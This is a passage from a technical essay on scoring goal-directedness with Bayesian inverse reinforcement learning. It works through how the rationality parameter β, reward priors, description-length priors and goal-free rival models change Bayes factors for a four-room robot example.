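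Past the peak, the score falls because of the first robot's two visits to B and C. For large β the model gives each of these visits a probability of about e^(−β), so each unit of β lowers the score by about 2 nats. The Bayes factor falls below 1 at β = 6.2, and by β = 10 random choice explains the robot's visits far better than a goal does. An observer who assumes near-perfect rationality would therefore conclude that the robot has no goal, even though it went to the same room eight times in ten.

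For the near-random robot, every positive β gives a lower Bayes factor than β = 0. At β = 0 the goal model is the same as the uniform model, so the robot's best Bayes factor is exactly 1.

### Fixing β in advance

Many papers on reward learning leave β out, which sets it to 1, or choose a value by rule of thumb. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much harm this does. In their gridworlds, the colours of the squares determined the reward, and the observer used exact Bayesian inference over 1,000 candidate rewards. They compared a default β of 1, the true β, and a β fitted in a separate calibration phase, where a simulated person pursued four known rewards and gave five pieces of feedback on each. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better reward estimates than the default and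 did about as well as the true β.

They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and proved why. When a person's choice earns less reward than the best one, the likelihood of the person's true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is the difference in reward. This likelihood shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, as it did for the first robot's visits to B and C. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards at any β, including one that is too low.

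That reassurance does not apply to measuring goal-directedness. If a robot enters room A ten times out of ten, its Bayes factor is 155 (5.0 nats) at β = 1 and 4⁹ = 262,144 (12.5 nats) in the limit of large β. A is the inferred goal at both values of β, but the score at β = 1 is less than half as large. Underestimating β is still safer than overestimating it, because a β near 0 pulls every score towards 0 nats, whereas a β that is too high can produce strongly negative scores for agents that plainly have goals.

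Calibrating β has an advantage over using a default value, because the estimate comes from data other than the choices the observer wants to score. But the observer must give the agent a known reward and be confident that the agent is pursuing it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard even with people, and describe it as "incepting" a reward into someone's head. With an unfamiliar system, calibration assumes that the system pursues a goal, which is what the score is meant to establish.

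### Fitting β to the same choices

The observer could instead use the β at which the first robot's Bayes factor peaks and report 195. This uses the data twice, first to choose β and then to judge how well the model with that β predicts. Since β = 0 is always available, the score can never be negative. For records of ten rounds, any tally more uneven than (4,3,2,1) gets a positive score, and a robot choosing at random produces such a tally 43% of the time. The scores are often small, but the method is a poor test for a goal because it can never give evidence against one.

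The problem becomes worse if the observer also leaves out the normaliser Z. Whenever the Q-values of the observed actions have a positive sum, the likelihood then rises without limit as β grows, so the best fit is an infinitely rational agent. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) identify the choice of likelihood as probably the weakest point of Ramachandran and Amir's method.

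### Averaging over a prior on β

Averaging treats β as an unknown with a prior, as the first calculation treated the reward. The simplest version puts the prior on p, the probability that the robot enters its favoured room, and makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. When one room is best, this is the same as Orseau and colleagues' average over the error rate ε, since ε = 1 − p. The first robot therefore scores 4.1 nats again. This is a Bayes factor of 59, with evidence of 5.67 × 10⁻⁵ against 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ for the uniform model.

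The drop from 195 to 59 comes from not knowing β beforehand. This is a loss of 1.2 nats, close to the 1.15 given by the usual rule of thumb, which subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each fitted parameter. If the observer chooses the prior before seeing the data, the Bayes factor averages exactly 1 over the records that a random chooser would produce, so a random chooser reaches 59 or more with probability at most 1/59. Fitting β to the same choices gives no such guarantee.

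A flat prior on p gives a non-flat prior on β, with half of its weight below ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and a quarter below zero. The table shows how the Bayes factor changes with other priors, again with one room worth 1.

| Prior | Bayes factor, (8,1,1,0) | Bayes factor, (3,3,2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| p uniform from 0 to 1 | 59 | 0.34 |
| p uniform from 1/4 to 1 (β at least 0) | 79 | 0.27 |
| β exponential with mean 1 | 39 | 0.56 |
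| β uniform from 0 to 10 | 40 | 0.090 |
| β uniform from 0 to 100 | 4.0 | 0.0090 |
| β uniform from 0 to 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.0009 |

Excluding negative values raises the first robot's Bayes factor from 59 to 79, because the goal model no longer puts a quarter of its prior on avoidance. It also removes the odd result in the previous section, where D was a more likely goal than B even though the robot never went to D.

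The first four priors give the first robot a Bayes factor between 39 and 79, a spread of 0.7 nats. This is much less than the spread with a fixed β, where choosing 1 or 10 moved the score by more than 10 nats. But the last two rows show that the result still depends on the choice of prior. Although a prior from 0 to 1,000 seems to express ignorance about β, it puts nearly all of its weight on robots that almost never err, so random choice explains the first robot's behavior better. Each tenfold widening of the range divides the robot's Bayes factor by ten, without limit.

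The observer needs to commit to a plausible range for the product of β and the reward, even though behaviour cannot fix the scale of the reward. A prior that treats all scales alike would give equal weight to every doubling of β, from 1 to 2 as much as from 100 to 200. Its total weight is infinite, so the observer has to cut it off, say at 1/M and M. As M grows, half of the weight moves to values of β near 0, where the Bayes factor is 1, and half to very large values, where it is 0. Both robots' scores then approach 0.5, and the measure no longer distinguishes purposeful behaviour from near-random behaviour. The observer can set the range through either the prior on β or the width of the reward prior. For the single-room rewards, a β uniform from 0 to 10 is equivalent to a β of 1 and a reward uniform from 0 to 10.

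### Published attempts to estimate β and the reward together

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on β, which they write as η, and infer it jointly with the reward. They use a gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 in the experiments, which makes it the exponential prior in the table. They set the reward scale by making each reward the probability of a payoff, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Their basic algorithm, a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, repeatedly draws a reward and a β from their priors, computes the Boltzmann policy, and moves to the new pair with a probability that depends on how well that policy predicts the observed actions.

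They tested it on 100 randomly generated environments per setting, with demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann rule at various values of β, and ran the sampler for 10,000 steps. Its recommended policies did better than the demonstrators by the demonstrators' own rewards, even when the demonstrators were close to optimal. The older methods they tried, including their implementation of Ramachandran and Amir's, generally did not improve on the demonstrator. This shows that treating β as unknown need not prevent learning a useful reward. It does not show that the inferred β was right, because they measured the value that each policy lost.

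Anyone reimplementing the sampler should check the line of the published pseudocode that divides each candidate's likelihood by its prior density. The derivation in the text does not support this division, because the candidates are already drawn from the prior and the prior terms cancel. Following the line literally would remove the effect of the gamma prior, so the sampler would treat every β as equally likely beforehand. Someone interested only in good policies might not notice, but the results above show that scores depend heavily on that prior.

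Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate a separate β for each of several demonstrators of differing skill. Each demonstrator i also has a personal distortion εᵢ of the shared reward θ, and the algorithm searches for the values of θ, βᵢ and εᵢ that make the demonstrations most probable. The confound appears in their proof, which combines these quantities into the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), and they note that the best-fitting θ is not unique.

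If demonstrators share a reward without personal distortions, however, the ratio of their β values does not depend on the reward's scale. Suppose a third robot also wants room A but gets there only five times in ten. When A is worth 1, the best-fitting β is ln 3 = 1.10 for this robot and 2.48 for the first. When A is worth 100, both values are 100 times smaller, but the first robot's β is still 2.26 times the third's. If each robot can have its own distortion, we can no longer compare them even in this way, because a distortion that stretches one robot's reward has the same effect as a larger β.

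Virk and colleagues separate reward from the temperature τ = 1/β in two-player zero-sum games by assuming that they know the overall size of the reward. They estimate the ratio of reward to temperature from the logarithms of the observed choice frequencies, then use the known size to recover both. They prove that this works only if play is not uniform, since uniform play could come from indifferent players or from completely random ones.

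In their main comparison, each player had ten actions, the reward had five components and an overall size of 1, and the true τ was 2. With 10,000 observed rounds, the error in the inferred reward, averaged over 50 trials, was 0.124 when the method estimated τ and 0.140 when it was given the true τ. The error rose to 0.503 when the method assumed τ = 1 and to 1.045 when it assumed τ = 4. These last two errors are almost exactly what the confound alone would produce, since halving τ halves the inferred reward and doubling τ doubles it, giving errors of 0.5 and 1.0.

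In another test, Virk and colleagues gave the method wrong values for the reward's size, from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. The method still estimated the relative importance of the reward's components accurately, but its estimate of the temperature τ was proportional to the assumed size. The method therefore measures the ratio of τ to the reward's size, and gets τ by multiplying that ratio by the assumed size.

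### Whether the fitted β can be the score

A fitted β is 0 for a random chooser, grows as choices become more consistent, and requires no computation beyond the estimation itself, so it is a natural candidate for measuring goal-directedness. The first obstacle is that it depends on the scale of the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues find a best-fitting β of log 2 = 0.69 for the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, when getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If missing it is worth 0 instead, β becomes log 4 = 1.39, although the mouse's score of 0.19 nats per decision stays the same.

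Even with an agreed convention for the scale, such as making the best outcome worth 1 and the worst worth 0, the fitted β depends on how much the agent's choices matter. For example, a walker in a long corridor might receive a reward of 1 on reaching the end, have a discount factor of 0.9, and turn toward the end four times in five. Five steps from the end, a wrong turn lowers the Q-value by 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.125, because the walker has to come back. Twenty steps away, it lowers the Q-value by only 0.026. The fitted β is therefore 11 for a record made five steps from the end and 54 for one made twenty steps away, though the walker is equally reliable in both places.

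β also reflects skill and the difficulty of the task. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to show a robot what to do in a gridworld, using deliberately slippery controls, and to choose the better of two routes. The same people with the same goals were close to optimal at comparing routes, but their demonstrations were noisy enough that fitting β to them gave better rewards than the default of 1. A score based on β would rate people as more goal-directed when choosing routes than when steering along them.

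In simulations of people with a systematic bias, β could also vary with the goal. When the simulated people neglected the future, the fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward they pursued. When they overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes, it varied considerably between rewards, and at the extreme settings no reward fitted their behaviour well at any β. In such a case the model is bad, so even the best-fitting β is weak evidence about the person.

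Finally, the fitted β does not reflect how much evidence there is. A robot that plays only two rounds and enters room A in both has an infinite fitted β, but its Bayes factor cannot exceed 4, or 1.4 nats. A robot with a tally of (80,10,10,0) has a fitted β of 2.48 and a Bayes factor of 65 nats at that β. Ranking by β would put the robot with two visits above the one with a hundred, even though a random chooser has a one in four chance of entering the same room in both rounds.

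## Choosing a prior that favours simple rewards

The reward prior helps set the scale of the rewards and determines which goals are likely before the observer sees the agent act. So far the four-room example has used a short list of equally likely rewards. In a large MDP, any state could have any reward, so the observer can't list every reward function and needs a rule that gives each one a prior weight. Favouring simple rewards is a natural choice, since Ng and Russell argued for inferring rewards because they describe behaviour briefly. But a simple reward can mean one that has small values, has few non-zero values, varies smoothly, or takes few bits to write down, and these definitions lead to different scores.

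### Priors on the reward in each state

Ramachandran and Amir offer priors for several kinds of problem. Most treat the rewards of different states as independent, so the prior for a whole reward function is the product of the priors for its states. An observer who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior, which makes all values from −Rmax to Rmax equally likely in every state.

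If most states probably have negligible rewards, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior. Both peak at zero, but the log density falls with the square of the reward under a Gaussian and with its absolute value under a Laplacian. Under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, rewards of 1 in two rooms have e ≈ 2.7 times the density of a reward of 2 in one room. Under a Laplacian with density proportional to e^(−|r|), the two have the same density. The Laplacian therefore penalises concentrating reward in a few states less than the Gaussian does, though it does not favour it.

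For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. But the formula they give is symmetric, so on average half of the states have rewards above the midpoint. It puts about 20% of its weight on each of the top and bottom tenths of the range. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 would match their description better, because its mean is a tenth of the maximum reward.

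Their last prior drops independence. It comes from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way:

P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states, J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With the minus sign as printed, neighbours tend to agree only if J is negative. If rewards can only be 1 or −1, H is 0 and J = −1, two states that neighbour only each other are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to have the same reward as opposite ones.

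Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state consists of the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one such feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards because, for example, it no longer matters whether a door is locked once the agent has the treasure. In games with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Ising prior led to significantly smaller errors in the inferred reward than uniform and Gaussian priors. The result shows that background knowledge helps in a setting built to have the structure that the prior assumes.

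The prior can have a large effect on the inferred reward and almost none on the policy. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim divided a 24 × 24 grid into 36 regions, drew a reward for each region from a Gaussian, and searched for the most probable rewards given ten demonstrations of 50 steps. Replacing a uniform prior with the true Gaussian reduced the reward error from 4.45 to 0.83, but the learned policies lost about the same amount of value, 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian. Good policies are therefore weak evidence that the prior is suitable for computing a goal-directedness score.

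### Exact zeros and the most probable reward

Ramachandran and Amir state that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. That algorithm looks for a reward that makes the observed action much better than the next best one in every state, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty is the logarithm of a Laplacian density, up to a constant. The rest of the correspondence looks looser, and the paper omits the proof. Under the normalised Boltzmann rule, the log-likelihood levels off once the gap between the best and second-best action is large, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps growing with the gap. (Ng and Russell also had an algorithm for sampled trajectories, which Choi and Kim match with a uniform prior.)

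The penalty on absolute values is known for producing exact zeros. The first robot's tally is (8,1,1,0). With β = 1 and a Laplacian prior density proportional to e^(−|r|) for each room, the most probable reward is ln 7 ≈ 1.95 in room A and exactly 0 in the other three. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the most probable rewards are all nonzero, at about 1.36, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.78.

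The zeros appear only at the single best reward. A Laplacian is a continuous distribution, so any given room's reward has zero probability of being exactly 0, both before and after the observer sees the data. Typical rewards from this prior are far from sparse. The probability that at least three of the four rooms have rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 is about one in 300. The evidence is an average over the prior, so it hardly reflects the sparsity of the best reward.

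Choi and Kim's argument for using the most probable reward depends on the same difference between a point and an average. In a chain of five states, they computed the posterior for the rewards of the two end states, with the other three known. The expert's behaviour was optimal under the most probable reward but not under the posterior's average reward. Someone who wants to imitate the expert can therefore sensibly prefer the single most probable reward, but a goal-directedness score needs the average.

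An observer who wants the average to include sparse rewards needs a prior that gives positive probability to exact zeros. A spike-and-slab prior does this by setting the reward in each state to exactly zero with probability 1 − w (the spike) and otherwise drawing it from a broad distribution (the slab). When w is small, most of the prior weight falls on rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Any state can be a goal, so the observer does not have to list goals by hand.

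### Sparse and dense rewards in the four rooms

The table groups the possible rewards by the number of rooms with non-zero reward. Rooms with zero reward are equally attractive, so they are equally likely to be visited. For each set of rooms with non-zero reward, the prior on the reward values makes every division of visits among those rooms and the zero-reward group equally likely. Sets of the same size have equal weight. The Bayes factors compare the goal model with random choice.

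| Rooms with a non-zero reward | Best fit above random choice, (8,1,1,0) | Bayes factor, (8,1,1,0) | Bayes factor, (3,3,2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 nats | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6.66 nats | 59 | 0.34 |
| Two | 7.47 nats | 45 | 0.20 |
| Three or four | 7.47 nats | 41 | 0.15 |

The row with one non-zero room is the flat prior on p from the previous section. Freeing all four rewards raises the first robot's best fit from 6.66 to 7.47 nats, because the model can now also represent that the robot never enters D. Yet the Bayes factor falls from 59 to 41. The extra freedom spreads the prior over many patterns of visits that the robot did not produce, such as one in which it goes equally often to A and B and rarely anywhere else. (Two non-zero rooms already reach the best fit of 7.47, with a positive reward in A and a very negative one in D.)

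The observer gets a single spike-and-slab score by averaging the rows of the table, weighting each by its prior probability. With w = 1/4, the first robot's Bayes factor is 37. This is lower than in any row with a non-zero reward, because the prior gives the all-zero reward, which predicts random choice, a weight of 0.75⁴ = 0.32. If the observer excludes the all-zero reward, on the grounds that an agent indifferent to everything has no goal, the first robot's Bayes factor rises to 54 and the near-random robot's falls from 0.51 to 0.29.

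The advantage of sparse rewards grows with the number of options. Suppose there are 100 rooms, and the robot enters one of them eight times and two others once each. Single-room rewards score 26.1 nats more than random choice. A flat prior on all 100 choice probabilities scores only 10.2 nats more, because it gives most of its weight to robots that spread their visits much more widely.

### When a dense reward is only a habit

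With all four rewards free, the goal model can produce any set of choice probabilities in which every room has some chance. To make the robot enter a room with probability p at β = 1, the observer sets that room's reward to log p. A habit model, which gives each door a fixed probability regardless of what is behind it, can produce the same set. If both models have the same prior on the choice probabilities, they have the same evidence for any behaviour. The Bayes factor of 41 in the last row of the table therefore supports a habit as much as a goal. Single-room rewards do better than the habit model by a factor of 59/41, or 0.38 nats, which is very weak evidence from ten rounds.

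The same thing happens in larger MDPs if the observer puts rewards on state-action pairs, as Choi and Kim do. Setting every state value v(s) to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula from the first section gives the reward R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), which reproduces any policy π that gives every action nonzero probability. A reward on states alone is more restrictive. On the 100-square grid it has 100 values, and the policy has 300 independent probabilities, so most policies do not follow from any state reward. Because of this restriction, a dense goal model can make predictions that a habit model does not.

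The doors in the second hallway lead to the same rooms in a different order. Suppose the robot has a correct map and, in each hallway, enters the four rooms 8, 1, 1 and 0 times. If each room has its own reward, the goal model must use the same four rewards in both hallways, and with a flat prior on the choice probabilities it scores 10.0 nats against random choice. If each door in each hallway has its own reward, the goal model is the same as a habit model with separate probabilities for each hallway, and it scores 7.4. Single-room rewards score 10.4. The robot's consistency across hallways therefore counts in favour of a goal only if the model has to use the same rewards in both.

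Restricting rewards to states excludes some real goals. For example, a robot might avoid sharp turns to save its battery, and a reward that depends only on location cannot express that goal. An observer who suspects such a goal could include a penalty for each type of action that is the same in every state, which adds only a few parameters.

### Constants that a sampler can ignore

If the prior is wrong by a constant factor, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler still works because it needs only ratios of posterior probabilities, but the evidence is wrong by the same factor.

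Their Laplacian prior shows how easily this can go wrong. The printed density for the reward r in one state is

P(r) = (1/2σ) exp(−|r|/2σ).

The exponential integrates to 4σ, so the whole expression integrates to 2 instead of 1. The correct factor in front is 1/(4σ). With N independent states, the mistake multiplies the evidence by 2^N. For the five states of the four-room example, this adds 3.5 nats to the score, more than the first robot's score of 3.0 in the first calculation. For the 100-square grid, it adds 69 nats.

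The Beta density in the same paper lacks its normalising constant, so it integrates to π × Rmax in each state instead of 1. With Rmax = 1 and five states, this adds 5.7 nats to the log prior. The uniform prior also needs its factor of 1/(2Rmax) for each state. The Ising prior's constant Z is harder to compute, because it depends on J and H and requires a sum or integral over all reward functions at once. If the rewards have no bounds, Z is infinite for any J other than 0.

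Ramachandran and Amir also mention a prior with P(R) = 1 for all real rewards, for observers who do not want to specify a maximum. This prior is improper, meaning its total weight is infinite. Adding a constant to every room's reward changes no choices, so any reward that fits at all lies on an infinite line of rewards that fit equally well, and the integral for the evidence diverges. The posterior also has infinite total weight, so a sampler will drift along that line forever.

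Fixing one room's reward at zero removes this problem but leaves two others. For the near-random robot, the remaining integral is finite, and a prior density of 1 gives a Bayes factor of 11.6 in favour of a goal. A density of 10 would give 116, and nothing justifies choosing one density over the other. For the first robot, the integral is still infinite because the robot never entered D, so the model fits the data almost equally well however low the reward in D is.

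### The width of the prior

The observer can still choose how widely a normalised prior spreads the rewards, and doubling this width has the same effect on the score as doubling β.

One family of priors lets us calculate the effect exactly. Let each room's reward be the logarithm of a number that follows a gamma distribution with shape α, independently of the other rooms. With β = 1, the probability that the model gives to ten choices with room counts n_A, n_B, n_C and n_D is then

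Γ(4α)/Γ(4α + 10) × Π Γ(α + n_i)/Γ(α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the product runs over the rooms. A large α gives a narrow prior on the rewards and a small α a wide one. At α = 1 all choice probabilities are equally likely, which is the dense prior of the earlier table.

| Shape α | Standard deviation of each reward | Bayes factor, (8,1,1,0) | Bayes factor, (3,3,2,2) |
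|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.4 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 41 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 52 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 17 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.33 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

A very narrow prior works like a β near 0, so both Bayes factors approach 1. A very wide prior works like a very large β, so the first robot's two visits to B and C bring its Bayes factor below 1.

An overly wide prior lowers the Bayes factor more for dense rewards than for sparse ones. With a single non-zero room, making the range of β ten times wider eventually divides the Bayes factor by ten, as the previous section showed. In the dense family, making the prior on the rewards ten times wider eventually divides it by about a hundred. The robot entered three different rooms, so the rewards in B and C must both be within a few units of the reward in A, and a prior ten times wider makes each of these about ten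 times less likely.

An observer could estimate the width from the data, and Gaussian-process IRL does something like this. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, model the reward as an unknown function of a state's features, such as its distance from certain objects. Their prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which makes states with similar features likely to have similar rewards, much as the Ising prior does for neighbouring states. Its kernel, the formula for how strongly two states' rewards correlate, includes an overall variance and a weight for each feature. The algorithm adjusts these while it fits the reward, and a penalty pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

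They tested it on 32 × 32 grids scattered with coloured objects, where the reward depended on the distance to objects of two colours and the other colours were irrelevant. With 16 or more example paths, the learned rewards produced policies as good as those from the true reward, even when more irrelevant colours were added. A Laplacian prior improved a competing method that used a weighted sum of the features, but no weighted sum could represent the true reward.

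In ordinary regression, where the function's outputs are known, the term that tunes the kernel is a marginal likelihood. In IRL the outputs are the unknown rewards, and Levine and colleagues use their most probable values instead of integrating over them. They point out that the objective can then grow without limit as the overall variance and the rewards shrink to zero together, and they add a further prior to prevent this. In the four-room example, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.01 has a density of about 2.5 million at zero reward, so the combined objective there is 14.7 nats above the uniform model's log-likelihood, whatever the behaviour. The evidence avoids this problem because it integrates over the rewards. A narrow prior has a high density only in a tiny region, so the Bayes factor approaches 1 as the prior narrows.

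Choosing the width that maximises the true evidence is safer, but like fitting β to the choices being scored, it can never give evidence against a goal. The first robot would get 52, the highest value in the table, and the near-random robot would get 1.

### Description length

Another approach gives each goal a prior weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits needed to write the goal down. Each extra bit halves the weight, which lowers the log prior by 0.69 nats. If the observer numbers the rooms 00, 01, 10 and 11, the goal "room A" takes two bits and has a weight of 1/4, as in the first calculation.

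The lengths must come from a prefix-free code, in which no description is the beginning of another, so that the weights sum to at most 1. If every string of bits described a different goal, there would be 2ⁿ goals of length n with a weight of 2^(−n) each, so each length would contribute 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. If the weights under a prefix-free code sum to less than 1, the observer has to divide by that sum or accept that the evidence is too low by that factor.

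Averaged over the robot's reliability p, the goal "room A" predicts the first robot's ten choices 5.46 nats better than random choice does, before accounting for the prior. That is enough to offset the prior's penalty for a seven-bit description, but not for an eight-bit one. Ten rounds therefore cannot support a goal that takes eight or more bits to describe, even one that leads the robot to A just as often.

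The choice of code also affects the score. Suppose the observer uses the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the four rooms. With a flat prior on p, the first robot's Bayes factor is 118 if A has the shortest code, but 30 if D has the shortest and A has a three-bit code. For rich languages, a standard theorem limits how much description lengths can differ between languages, because a program can translate one language into another. But the translator may be thousands of bits long, while the behaviour may provide only a few nats of evidence.

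### Goals as logical specifications

Rewards that depend only on the current state cannot express some simple goals. In an example from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a robot on a grid must reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must step on a drying tile before charging. Whether a charging tile is good therefore depends on where the robot has been. The state could include this history, but the number of states then grows exponentially. Rewards also do not always carry over to new environments. In another of the paper's examples, a reward learned from demonstrations makes the robot avoid lava, but when one charging tile is missing, the same reward leads the robot straight through the lava.

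They replace the reward with a specification, which is a set of acceptable sequences of states and actions. A sequence either satisfies it or does not. Let q be the probability that random actions satisfy the specification and p the fraction of demonstrations that do. Their posterior for a specification is approximately proportional to exp(M × KL), where M is the number of demonstrations and

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

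If p is below q, the specification gets probability zero. Without that rule, "enter B, C or D" would score as well as "enter A", because the formula is symmetric between a specification and its opposite.

Each of the first robot's ten rounds counts as a demonstration. For "enter A", the observed success rate is p = 0.8 and the rate under random choice is q = 0.25, which gives 10 × 0.666 = 6.66 nats. This is the best fit a single-room reward can achieve, because the method uses the observed success rate as if it were known in advance. "Enter A or B" gets only 3.7 nats, because random choice satisfies it half the time.

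This method excludes specifications that the robot meets less often than chance and gives all other candidates the same prior weight, so it works only if the list of candidates is well chosen. Suppose all ten rounds count as one demonstration and the list includes the specification "make exactly these ten choices in this order". Random choice satisfies this specification with probability 1/4¹⁰, so it gets 13.9 nats, twice as much as "enter A". The near-random robot would get the same 13.9 nats for its own sequence. A description-length prior cancels this gain completely, because writing down ten choices among four rooms takes 20 bits, which lowers the log prior by 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats. The made-to-fit goal for Dennett's lectern fails for the same reason.

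Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, add a simplicity prior of this type. Their specifications are finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of events one at a time and either accept or reject it at the end. The size of an automaton is the length of its binary encoding. Its posterior probability is proportional to exp(−U), where

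U = size + θ × surprise,

and the surprise is minus the log-probability of the demonstrations under a maximum causal entropy agent pursuing that task. With θ = 1, as in their experiments, each bit of description costs a full nat instead of 0.69, so the prior favours short descriptions more strongly than 2^(−length) does. A 20-bit task loses 6.1 nats more than it would under that rule.

In their experiments on an 8 × 8 grid, the search found the rule about drying off before charging from one or two demonstrations, and it was much faster than trying automata in order of size. The learned automata still differed from the true task in ways that could not be learned from the demonstrations. They note that if a task includes avoiding some type of tile and the grid contains none, nobody can learn this from the demonstrations. A simplicity prior leaves such a rule out, since it lengthens the description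 without improving predictions. The agent then scores slightly higher than it would with the full goal, but the inferred goal is incomplete.

The encoding matters here too. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* repeats these experiments but describes each task as several small automata instead of one large one. Tasks that split naturally into separate rules then have shorter descriptions, so the search favours them more.

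### Goals as programs

A programming language can describe even richer goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied the goals people invent by asking participants to make up a single-player game in a simulated child's bedroom. They collected 98 games and translated each into a program in a small formal language. Each program reads a record of what the player did and returns a score. The five most common structures made up almost half of all the structures in the programs, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once.

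This mixture suggests that length alone may not be a good measure of which goals people have. Davidson and colleagues instead trained a scoring function to tell the real games from randomly corrupted versions, and used it to measure how human-like a program is. The score combines 89 features of a program, including its size, whether parts of it are redundant and how closely the parts relate to each other. In a test, 100 raters gave new games that the model generated close to human examples similar ratings to the real ones. Generated games further from the human examples did worse on several measures, including how human-like they seemed.

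Such a score could serve as a prior for human goals, but the observer would first have to turn it into probabilities that add up to 1 over infinitely many programs. A prior learned from people's games might also give little weight to the goals of an animal or a machine.

Recent work uses large language models to write the reward programs. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) give a model examples of expert and random behaviour and prompt it to write reward functions in Python. An evolutionary search keeps the functions that best separate expert states from the others, and the model rewrites them using the cases they get wrong. On a simulated four-legged walking task, agents trained on these rewards scored an average of up to 6,085, compared with 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward.

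Their measure of quality contains no penalty for length. They claim only that writing the reward as code acts as an implicit regulariser, meaning that it discourages overfitting. The language model determines which programs the search tries, so its biases act as an unstated prior. The search also returns only the best program it finds, not an average over programs. To compute a goal-directedness score, an observer could use the model to propose candidate rewards, but would need to give each an explicit prior weight and account for the many programs the model never proposed.

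Programs can also describe behaviour without mentioning a goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write programs that map what an agent observes directly to its actions, and uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they predict the agent. For the first robot, such a program might choose door A eight times in ten and otherwise pick another door at random. This program is about as short as one that rewards being in room A, and it makes the same predictions.

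## Choosing what the goal explanation is compared with

An observer who compares the goal explanation only with blind guessing will miss a goal-free program of about the same length that predicts the first robot's choices just as well. *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2015) argues that data support a hypothesis only relative to its rivals. If the rivals make the data just as probable, the data don't favour the hypothesis, however well it predicts them. The observer therefore has to list the other possible causes of the behaviour, and the score depends on that list.

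### Blind guessing as the rival

The uniform model has no parameters and no prior, so every observer calculates the same probability for the observed behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal explanation only with this model, and interpret their measure as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The measure can be at most the logarithm of the number of options, summed over all decisions, which is 10 ln 4 = 13.9 nats for ten choices among four doors.

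Anything that behaves regularly can reach that ceiling, including a robot whose bent wheel takes it through door A every time. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide to fitting models to people's choices, warns against strawman rivals and asks for competing models that have a real chance of explaining the behaviour. Even its model of random responding, meant for participants who press buttons without attending to the task, includes a bias towards one button. A device model is a rival that maps situations directly to actions without any goal, and the simplest one in the four-room example is a guesser with such a bias.

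### Devices and agents in one calculation

Orseau and colleagues built their method around comparing the goal explanation with a mechanical one. They start from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, but the goal of reaching the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore count as an agent if the goal describes it better.

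They define a device as any function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and gives a probability for each possible next output. The device mixture averages over a set of such functions, each with a prior weight w_d:

M_d(D) = Σ w_d P(D | d).

The agent mixture does the same over utility functions u, which play the role of rewards:

M_g(D) = Σ w_u P(D | u).

For P(D | u) they use the ε-greedy rule, averaged over all error rates. Both mixtures are evidences in the sense used so far. Orseau and colleagues give them equal prior odds, so the prior cancels and

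P(agent | D) = M_g(D) / (M_g(D) + M_d(D)).

The result is a probability that contains the same information as a Bayes factor. If M_g is 21 times M_d, the probability of "agent" is 21/22 = 0.95. The calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures produced the behaviour.

### How much a description should cost

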